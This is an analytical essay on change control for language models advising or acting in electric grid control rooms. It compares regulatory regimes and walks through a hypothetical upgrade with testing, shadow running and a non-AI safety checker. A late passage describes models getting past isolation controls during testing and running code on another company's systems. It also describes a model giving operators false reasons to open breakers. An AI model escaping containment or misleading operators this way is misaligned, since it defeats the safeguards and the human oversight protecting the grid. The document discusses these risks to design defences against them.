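Suppose a plant has two feedwater pumps, each with its own analogue controller. The operator wants to replace both with digital controllers that run the same program. Each new controller may be more reliable than the old one, but a single programming error could stop both pumps at once. If the safety analysis covers only the loss of one pump, the operator probably needs an amendment. A utility that used one model both to recommend an action and to check it would create a similar weakness.

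The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change and reports a summary to the NRC at least every two years. The eight criteria date from a 1999 revision of the rule. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations, so anyone borrowing the criteria should check the current text.

In aviation, the maker of a system prepares a change impact analysis when its software changes. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, calls for records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. When engineers change the code, they follow these links to find which other functions the change could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. They also check whether the change affects timing, memory or the barriers that keep one program from interfering with another.

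Under US aviation rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. A company can approve minor changes by a method it has agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but major changes require much closer FAA involvement.

This method is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can trace a requirement such as "never recommend opening this breaker" to particular weights, the way engineers can trace a braking requirement to particular lines of code. The method still works for the ordinary software around a model, including a program that blocks forbidden actions.

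### What AI developers re-evaluate

The leading AI developers have their own rules on when a model needs a new safety evaluation. These rules mostly concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment when a model became notably more capable. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Another was six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies more on risk reports, published every three to six months.

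Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a safety review before public release and some large-scale internal uses if a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models, existing models if the conditions of their use changed significantly, and smaller updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

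OpenAI's staged reviews resemble the way a utility might move a model from a test room to giving live advice, but the utility would be looking for different problems. A new version that was slightly worse at reading outage requests, but no more dangerous in general, would be unlikely to trigger any of OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still release an update that a control room should reject.

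### Who decides and what users learn

In most of these regimes, the company that makes a change is also the first to decide whether it needs approval. The regimes differ widely in how much users learn about the change.

| Regime | Who first decides whether a change needs approval | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The device maker, under a plan the FDA has authorised | That the device has a plan, and what each update changed |
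| EU AI Act | The provider | Which changes the provider fixed in advance, from the instructions for use |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The carmaker, using a certified process | Before an over-the-air update, its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The plant operator | The operator is the user and writes the evaluation |
| US aircraft software | The manufacturer, by a method the FAA accepts | The new software version, and any changes to manuals or procedures |
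| AI developers' frameworks | The developer | Usually a report on the model's tests when a major version comes out |

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a flight-control program to let it move the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The program later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA had rules for examining such a change, but they depended on the manufacturer presenting it as significant.

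A utility depends on an AI vendor in a similar way, and vendors don't announce every change, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Even an honest vendor can't know which changes matter in a particular control room, so the utility needs its own way to detect them.

### What a utility could borrow

These regimes are mostly designed for applicants who control the software and can describe a change before making it. A utility that buys access to a general-purpose model usually can't do either. It doesn't know what the vendor will change in the next version, and the vendor may not know yet. "Replace the model with the vendor's next version" is too vague to count as a description of modifications in the FDA's sense. The utility also can't write a useful impact assessment for training changes it will never see.

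The utility can describe its own changes, however. A plan could cover adding a revised procedure to the model's library, correcting a prompt or connecting a newer version of a power-flow program. These changes are specific, and the utility can test and reverse them. It would be reasonable to allow them within limits fixed in advance and to treat a new model version as a separate, larger change.

The FDA's test protocol also works for a utility, because the utility can write it without knowing what the next model will be like. It can choose the cases, keep some of them hidden, set the limits and decide to compare every version with the first one it approved. But it must be able to refuse a version that fails. If the vendor is about to withdraw the old version, a utility that refuses the new one must use another approved model or have people do the work, a problem Imvaria never had with Fibresolve.

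The nuclear rule may be the best starting point for deciding which changes need outside approval. It requires the plant operator to know what the new equipment could do to the plant, but not to have written the software. A utility could answer some of the same questions if other software limited the model to a fixed list of actions. Planners could then study mistaken actions as they do for a RAS, and a new model version would not change the list. The question about likelihood is harder, because the utility would need evidence about the new version itself to show that it is not appreciably more likely to choose a wrong action from the list.

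Certifying the vendor's process, as Regulation No. 156 does for carmakers, would spare each utility from investigating the same vendor. But carmakers accept certification because they can't sell cars without it in markets that apply the regulation. Grid companies account for a tiny part of an AI vendor's sales, and NERC has no direct authority over the vendor. A firm that builds control-room software around the model has more reason to accept certification, and it can test new versions for many utilities. Each utility would still have to test with its own procedures and network, since a version that works for one may fail for another.

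## Applying change control to a model in a grid control room

A utility can review a change to an AI model only if somebody notices it. Keirsten Brager argued in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (September 2026) that many changes never enter the utility's review process. A vendor may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source. A vendor may also update the model, which changes the recommendation an operator sees.

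### Which model updates CIP-010 covers

Whether CIP-010 closes this gap depends mainly on where the model runs. If the utility runs an open-weight model on a server in its main control centre, the server falls under CIP-010-4, and the utility has to record the server's software in a baseline. It would be wiser to record the weights too, although a utility could argue that they are only data that the software reads. A new sentence in the system prompt or a revised procedure in the model's library is even less likely than the weights to appear in the baseline.

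If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the utility's own machines may hold only a browser or a small program that sends requests. When the vendor replaces the model, nothing on those machines changes, so the baseline stays the same, nobody has to approve the replacement, and the 35-day check for unauthorised changes finds nothing. Brager is right about this case. The same applies to control-room software that the utility installs locally but that calls a model elsewhere, because CIP-010 covers a new release of the software but not a new model behind it.

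Scope also depends on timing, because NERC's cyber security standards generally cover systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that opens lines by itself is in scope, while a tool that reviews tomorrow's outage requests probably isn't. A tool that recommends switching during an overload is harder to place, since an operator may follow its advice within minutes. Even for a model clearly in scope, CIP-010 requires testing of the security controls but not of the model's advice.

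Federal auditors have started to look at these tools. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) describes lessons from FERC staff's 2025 audits about checking third parties' compliance work and the risks of cloud services. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the staff reported in October 2026 that AI tools were increasingly common inside networks that the standards cover, and that companies generally controlled the tools but handled the tools' access in different ways. The staff put this lesson under CIP-004, which governs access to protected systems and information, but a vendor's update can change a tool's advice without changing its access.

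Brager would start with an inventory that lists each AI tool, where it runs, what it connects to, who uses it and how its output affects their work. The inventory should include tools that the standards don't cover, because they can cause operational problems too.

### The December 2025 guidance

The fullest official advice on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and covers operational technology (the computers that monitor and control physical equipment) in all kinds of infrastructure.

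The agencies concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. By safety, they mean preventing physical harm to people or property. They also advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. When a system only makes recommendations, they suggest feeding these into the owner's existing change management process.

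The agencies advise owners to update and validate models regularly. They say a new system should be tested on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic equipment outside the live system, and only then in production. They also advise owners to set operating limits that would reveal when a model change affects safety or performance. But they don't specify how much of the original testing an owner should repeat for a new version. They also recommend continually refining models with new operating data. Each refinement creates another version to validate, so an owner who followed this advice would need a fast way to test.

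The agencies want vendors to explain the AI features in their products and disclose where the models run. A vendor should also warn customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can run on their own premises. The agencies don't ask for notice of new model versions, so a utility would have to add that requirement to the contract. Otherwise, a vendor that considered an update harmless would not have to disclose it.

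### NERC's work on cloud services

NERC is drafting a separate set of cyber security standards, the 100-series, partly because the existing ones assume that a utility owns and controls its devices. Folkerth (2026), a member of the drafting team, explains in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* that standards written for devices do not fit cloud services. The team spent much of 2025 trying to adapt the existing standards but gave up because they needed too many changes.

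Under the new approach, the standards would set objectives and each company would write a security plan explaining how it meets them. A senior manager or delegate would approve the plan at least every 15 calendar months, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). The draft keeps a 15-minute test for deciding which services matter, but applies it wherever they run. A hosted model that switched lines would therefore count, closing part of the gap Brager describes.

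NERC invited informal comments between 8 July and 21 August 2026 on four drafts, which cover identifying systems, governance, system protection and suppliers. HSI's comparison with the existing standards doesn't match any of the four to CIP-010, so the rules on change management may still be to come. Faulhefer's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026) still described the series as proposed on 25 November. NERC aims to finish by the end of 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). If FERC then gave companies two years to prepare, as it did for CIP-010-5, the standards would not become mandatory before 2030.

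A quicker alternative, proposed in Energy Central, would amend the existing requirements and definitions, possibly by October 2028, but would postpone addressing risks that arise only in the cloud.

In the meantime, utilities can make some use of hosted models. Since January 2024 they have been able to store protected information, such as network diagrams and firewall rules, with a cloud provider. Faulhefer notes that encryption helps, because a provider without the keys can't use what it stores. But a hosted language model normally has to process readable text, so if an operator's question included a protected diagram, the utility would probably have to treat the vendor as having access to it.

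The US Department of Energy published a voluntary guide to cloud services on 1 December 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, the guide runs to 244 pages and includes 56 lists of controls for cloud providers, which a utility could give to a vendor during procurement. The department states that the guide is not for regulatory use. For now, contracts matter more than the guide, and Morgan Lewis suggests they may need terms on how openly a provider discloses its changes.

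### A worked upgrade

Suppose a utility's control room uses a hosted language model to help with line switching, which means opening or closing breakers to reroute power. When a line exceeds its normal rating, the model reads the alarms and procedures, runs a power-flow program and proposes an action. This happens about 20 times a day. The operator normally decides, but after a long trial the utility has let the current version, A, carry out 12 routine actions by itself. The vendor has released a successor, B.

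This utility is hypothetical, and its arrangement goes further than NERC or CISA recommends. Some of these decisions affect safety, because a switching mistake can put voltage on a line where a crew is working. The example is meant for estimating how long a careful transfer of authority would take.

The engineers first record everything that could change the model's answers:

| Component | What the utility records | Who can change it |
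|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor's identifier for the fixed version | The vendor |
| System prompt | The full text and its date | The utility |
| Tools | The versions of the power-flow program and its network model | The utility |
| Data sources | The edition of each procedure and a list of the live measurements | The utility |
| Serving software | Version, numerical precision and settings, as far as the vendor discloses them | The vendor |

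The vendor may disclose little about its serving software, so the utility also sends the model 300 fixed cases every night. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, as at the start of Anthropic's 2025 fault, at least one test case would be misrouted on 91% of nights. The model might still answer that case correctly, but repeating the test would improve the odds of noticing the fault.

The engineers then apply NERC's test for a functional modification. Version B monitors the same conditions and can take the same 12 actions, but its logic is different, and nobody can show that the vendor only corrected errors. That makes it a functional modification, so the engineers review the whole model.

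For the replay, they choose 3,000 logged cases and 600 simulated disturbances, and keep 1,000 of the logged cases hidden until they have finished adjusting the prompt. The disturbances include the loss of two lines at once, faulty measurements, and 60 cases in which an operator confidently states a wrong diagnosis. A full comparison runs each case three times on each of the two versions, for a total of 21,600 runs. At one minute per run and ten runs at a time, the comparison takes 36 hours.

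The power-flow program does most of the grading by calculating whether each proposed action would bring the line back within its rating, and whether the network could then survive the loss of another line. Engineers examine the cases where the versions disagree. If that happens in 5% of cases, they have 180 to review, which takes 60 hours at 20 minutes each.

Before the first run, the utility writes down its limits:

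- B may get no more than 1% of the logged cases wrong that A gets right.
- The corresponding limit against the first version that the utility ever approved is 2%, based on that version's saved answers.
- B must not propose any action that would overload another line in the simulated disturbances.
- B may accept the operator's wrong diagnosis in no more than 3 of the 60 cases.

Version B passes the first three tests and fails the last, accepting the wrong diagnosis 7 times. The engineers add an instruction to run the power-flow program before accepting any diagnosis. They repeat every test and add the hidden cases, and this time B accepts 2 wrong diagnoses and passes. By the 3/n rule, 600 simulated disturbances without a dangerous proposal are only enough evidence for a failure rate below about 1 in 200, and only for similar disturbances.

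The next step is shadow running, in which B receives the same live information as A for eight weeks and the utility records B's proposals without acting on them. This can reveal problems that don't appear in old logs, such as measurements that arrive late or out of order. If none of the 1,120 cases from those eight weeks contains an unsafe proposal, B's rate of unsafe proposals is probably below about 1 in 370. The operators don't see B's proposals during this step, so the utility doesn't learn how they will respond to them.

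The utility then gives B authority in stages. For six weeks, B only advises, and the operators carry out all switching. For the next six, B can start one of the 12 actions if the operator doesn't stop it within two minutes. For the next eight weeks, B can carry out alone only the four actions with the mildest consequences. If nothing goes wrong, it can then carry out all 12 alone.

| Step | Weeks | Days elapsed at the end | Basis |
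|---|---|---|---|
| Record and classify the change | 2 | 14 | CIP-010-4 for the record and PRC-012-2 for the test; Brager's questions add prompts and data sources |
| Replay and simulation, with one repair | 6 | 56 | CISA for tests outside the live system; FDA change control plans for limits set in advance |
| Shadow running | 8 | 112 | CISA for a later round of tests in production; recording without acting is the example's own |
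| Advice only | 6 | 154 | CISA and NERC for the operator's role |
| Action with a two-minute veto | 6 | 196 | The example's own |
| Four actions alone | 8 | 252 | The idea of gradual expansion comes from research on self-driving vehicles; the choice of four is the example's own |

All the durations, case counts and numerical limits are illustrative. A more cautious utility would want at least one summer and one winter in the record.

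The whole process takes 252 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in service for 427 days, so a utility that began the process on its release date would have had 175 days left to use the model with full authority. With Claude Opus 4.1, it would have had 113 days. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with a planned service life of 63 days, would go out of service a week into shadow running.

The utility needs to start the change process when B is released, rather than wait for the vendor to announce A's retirement. If it waited and got 60 days' notice, A would become unavailable four days after shadow running began, and the operators would have to do all the switching until B was ready. The utility also needs to choose vendors that keep old and new versions available together for several months.

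An outside review could make the schedule impossible. If the reliability coordinator treated the arrangement as a remedial action scheme and took the full four calendar months allowed, the total would reach at least 372 days, longer than Opus 4.1's service life. Running that review alongside the tests would shorten the total, but the coordinator would have to judge B before most of the evidence existed.

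### A fallback that people have practised

The utility also needs a way to stop using B. CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. In this example, ordinary software, without input from B, returns all switching to the operators if B has more than three proposals blocked in a day, fails to answer within 30 seconds twice in the same hour, or scores 2 percentage points lower on the nightly test.

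Version A is only a temporary fallback, because the vendor will withdraw it. The permanent fallback is the operators, working with their procedures and the power-flow program. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it, and a fallback that nobody has used for two years may fail during a storm that also cuts the connection to the vendor. In the example, one shift a month therefore works without the model.

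### Why the whole model needs review

NERC lets the reliability coordinator review only the modified part of a remedial action scheme (RAS), but a retrained model has no separate modified part to review, even if the model is very small.

Suppose the model calculates a score from a line's overload, x, measured in tens of percent, and the number of alarms, y. It proposes switching if the score is above 1:

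score = 0.6x + 0.2y

During a storm, a line is 10% above its rating and the same alarm arrives three times. The overload adds 0.6 to the score and each alarm adds 0.2, for a total of 1.2, so the model proposes switching. This is wrong because the repeated alarms contain no new information. The developer corrects the error by training the model on the storm case, which lowers each weight in proportion to its input. The overload weight falls from 0.6 to 0.57 and the alarm weight from 0.2 to 0.11. The storm case now scores 0.90, and the model correctly does not propose switching.

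On another day, a line is 15% above its rating, with one alarm. The old score was 1.10, and the model correctly proposed switching. The new score is 0.965, so the model no longer proposes it. The developer never trained the model on this case, but the scores in both cases depend on the same two weights.

An engineer could instead have added an explicit rule to count repeated alarms once. The storm case would then score 0.80, and the second case would still score 1.10. A reviewer can see from the rule that it affects only cases with repeated alarms, and can test only those.

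In a language model, billions of weights contribute to nearly every answer, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which answers a small adjustment will change. Training only an adapter doesn't solve this, because the adapter also contributes to every answer while it is switched on. The utility can concentrate its tests where it expects trouble, but it still has to test the model's other answers.

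### Limits enforced outside the model

The utility could save much of the 252 days if some of its safety did not depend on the model. In the example, the model cannot operate a breaker directly. It sends a proposal in a fixed format, such as "open breaker 14", to a separate program called a checker. The checker runs on the utility's own computer, contains no AI and carries out the action only if all of these conditions hold:

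- The action is one of the 12 on the approved list.
- No crew has a permit to work on the line.
- The measurements are less than a minute old.
- The power-flow program shows every line within its rating after the action, and also after the loss of any one further line.
- The checker has not carried out another action in the past 15 minutes.

If any condition fails, the checker blocks the proposal and alerts the operator. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's agents use a similar power-flow check.

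Engineers can review the checker like any other explicit logic, and study what would happen if each of the 12 actions were taken by mistake at the worst moment the conditions allow. The list, the conditions and that study stay the same when the vendor replaces the model. The utility could then give lasting approval to the checker's short list, and assess each new model version only for permission to choose from it. A poor choice would waste a switching operation or leave an overload for the operator to resolve, but the checker would limit the damage.

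Part of this protection depends on the model version. Suppose A made an unsafe proposal in 1 of 300 cases and the checker blocked 95% of those proposals. An unsafe action would then reach the grid in 1 of 6,000 cases. For B, the bound from shadow running was 1 in 370, which gives 1 in 7,400 with the same checker. But the 95% comes from A's mistakes. If B's mistakes were less obvious and the checker blocked only 80% of them, the figure would be 1 in 1,850. The list of 12 actions restricts every version equally, but the share of mistakes that the checker blocks has to be measured again for each one.

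Even a perfect program would miss some failures. If B fails to detect an overload, it makes no proposal, so the checker has nothing to block. A separate alarm has to alert the operator before the line reaches its emergency rating. The checker also can't correct errors in its information. If the network model leaves out a limit in somebody else's equipment, as AEMO's models did before the South Australian blackout, the checker will approve an action that the real network can't withstand.

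A series of permitted actions can also do harm. Each action might pass the power-flow test at two in the afternoon, but together they might leave the network badly arranged for the evening peak. Adding a forecast to the checker would help, but would also make it more complicated and harder to review. The checker also doesn't examine the explanations B gives operators, so if B gives a false reason for opening a breaker that is not on the list, the operator may open it by hand.

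The model might also find a way around the checker. Brager recounts Ampyx Cyber's summary of an OpenAI incident in July 2026, in which models under test got past isolation controls and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The checker should therefore hold the only credentials that can operate the breakers, and it should run on a machine that the model can reach only to submit proposals. Telling the model in its prompt to always use the checker would be a much weaker safeguard.

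### The cost of keeping an old version

A slow review protects the utility from bad updates, but it delays good ones. If the vendor fixes a security weakness only in B, the utility runs a known risk every week it stays on A. Updates can also sharply improve safety behaviour. A utility that had frozen Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have missed such an improvement in Mythos 5.2.

The utility can reduce this drawback by deciding separately whether to use a version and whether to give it authority to act. For an urgent fix, it could run the full comparison in 36 hours, split the 60 hours of review among three engineers, and put B into service as an adviser within a week. The operators would take over the 12 actions until B qualified for them again on the normal schedule. NERC's rules for relays make a similar allowance when a relay has failed and there is no time for the usual exchange with neighbouring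 companies. If a week is too long, the utility can switch the model off, provided the operators have kept in practice.

Reviews will still fall behind releases. If a new version came out every two months, four more would appear while the utility was reviewing B. If the utility changes versions only about once a year, it can use the replay alone to find out whether a newer version is worth adopting. For routine switching, where a power-flow program does the difficult calculations, the utility may lose little by skipping versions.

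The utility should also ask whether it needs a language model for the job. CISA and its partners advise owners to consider established technology first. A conventional optimisation program can search a list of 12 switching actions, and the utility decides when to update it. The language model could then read the procedures and explain the options. It would have no authority for the utility to withdraw when its version changes.

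### Small updates and large ones

Some software engineers would object to reviewing one large update a year. Small changes are easier to understand, test and reverse, and if performance drops after one, there are only a few possible causes. Replacing the model once a year changes thousands of answers at once, and operators have to relearn when to trust it.

Making changes one at a time makes sense for the parts that the utility controls. It can revise a procedure, replay the cases, and correct the prompt a week later. If it made both changes at the same time as a model upgrade, it might never find out which change caused a new mistake.

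The argument is weaker for the weights, because the utility can't ask the vendor to divide a retrained model into small pieces. The harm from small updates can also add up. An update that made 0.2% of cases worse would affect only 6 of the 3,000 logged cases, and the model's ordinary random variation could easily hide that. A utility that accepted frequent updates would need the comparison with its first approved version even more than a utility that upgraded once a year. It would also have trouble building an operating record, since it would log only a few weeks of cases for each version.

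### Tools that only advise

A 36-week process would be far too long for a program that searches operating procedures and shows the operator the original page. If every small tool had to go through it, staff might use unapproved ones instead. For a search tool, the utility could record the version and replay a few hundred questions, which might take a week.

However, human approval alone is not a good reason to skip testing. Operators who have followed good advice for months may stop checking it, and CISA and its partners warn that operators can miss safety information if the AI misses it. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows that an update can hurt performance even when people make every final choice themselves.

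How much review an advisory tool needs depends on whether the operator can check its answer in the time available. An engineer planning next week's outages can check it by running the power-flow program and asking a colleague. An operator with an overloaded line and hundreds of alarms may have two minutes, and will probably follow the tool's suggestion. If the tool will be used under that kind of time pressure, the utility should complete the replay and the shadow running even if the model never operates a breaker. It should also tell operators on the day the version changes and show them the kinds of cases where the new version did worse.
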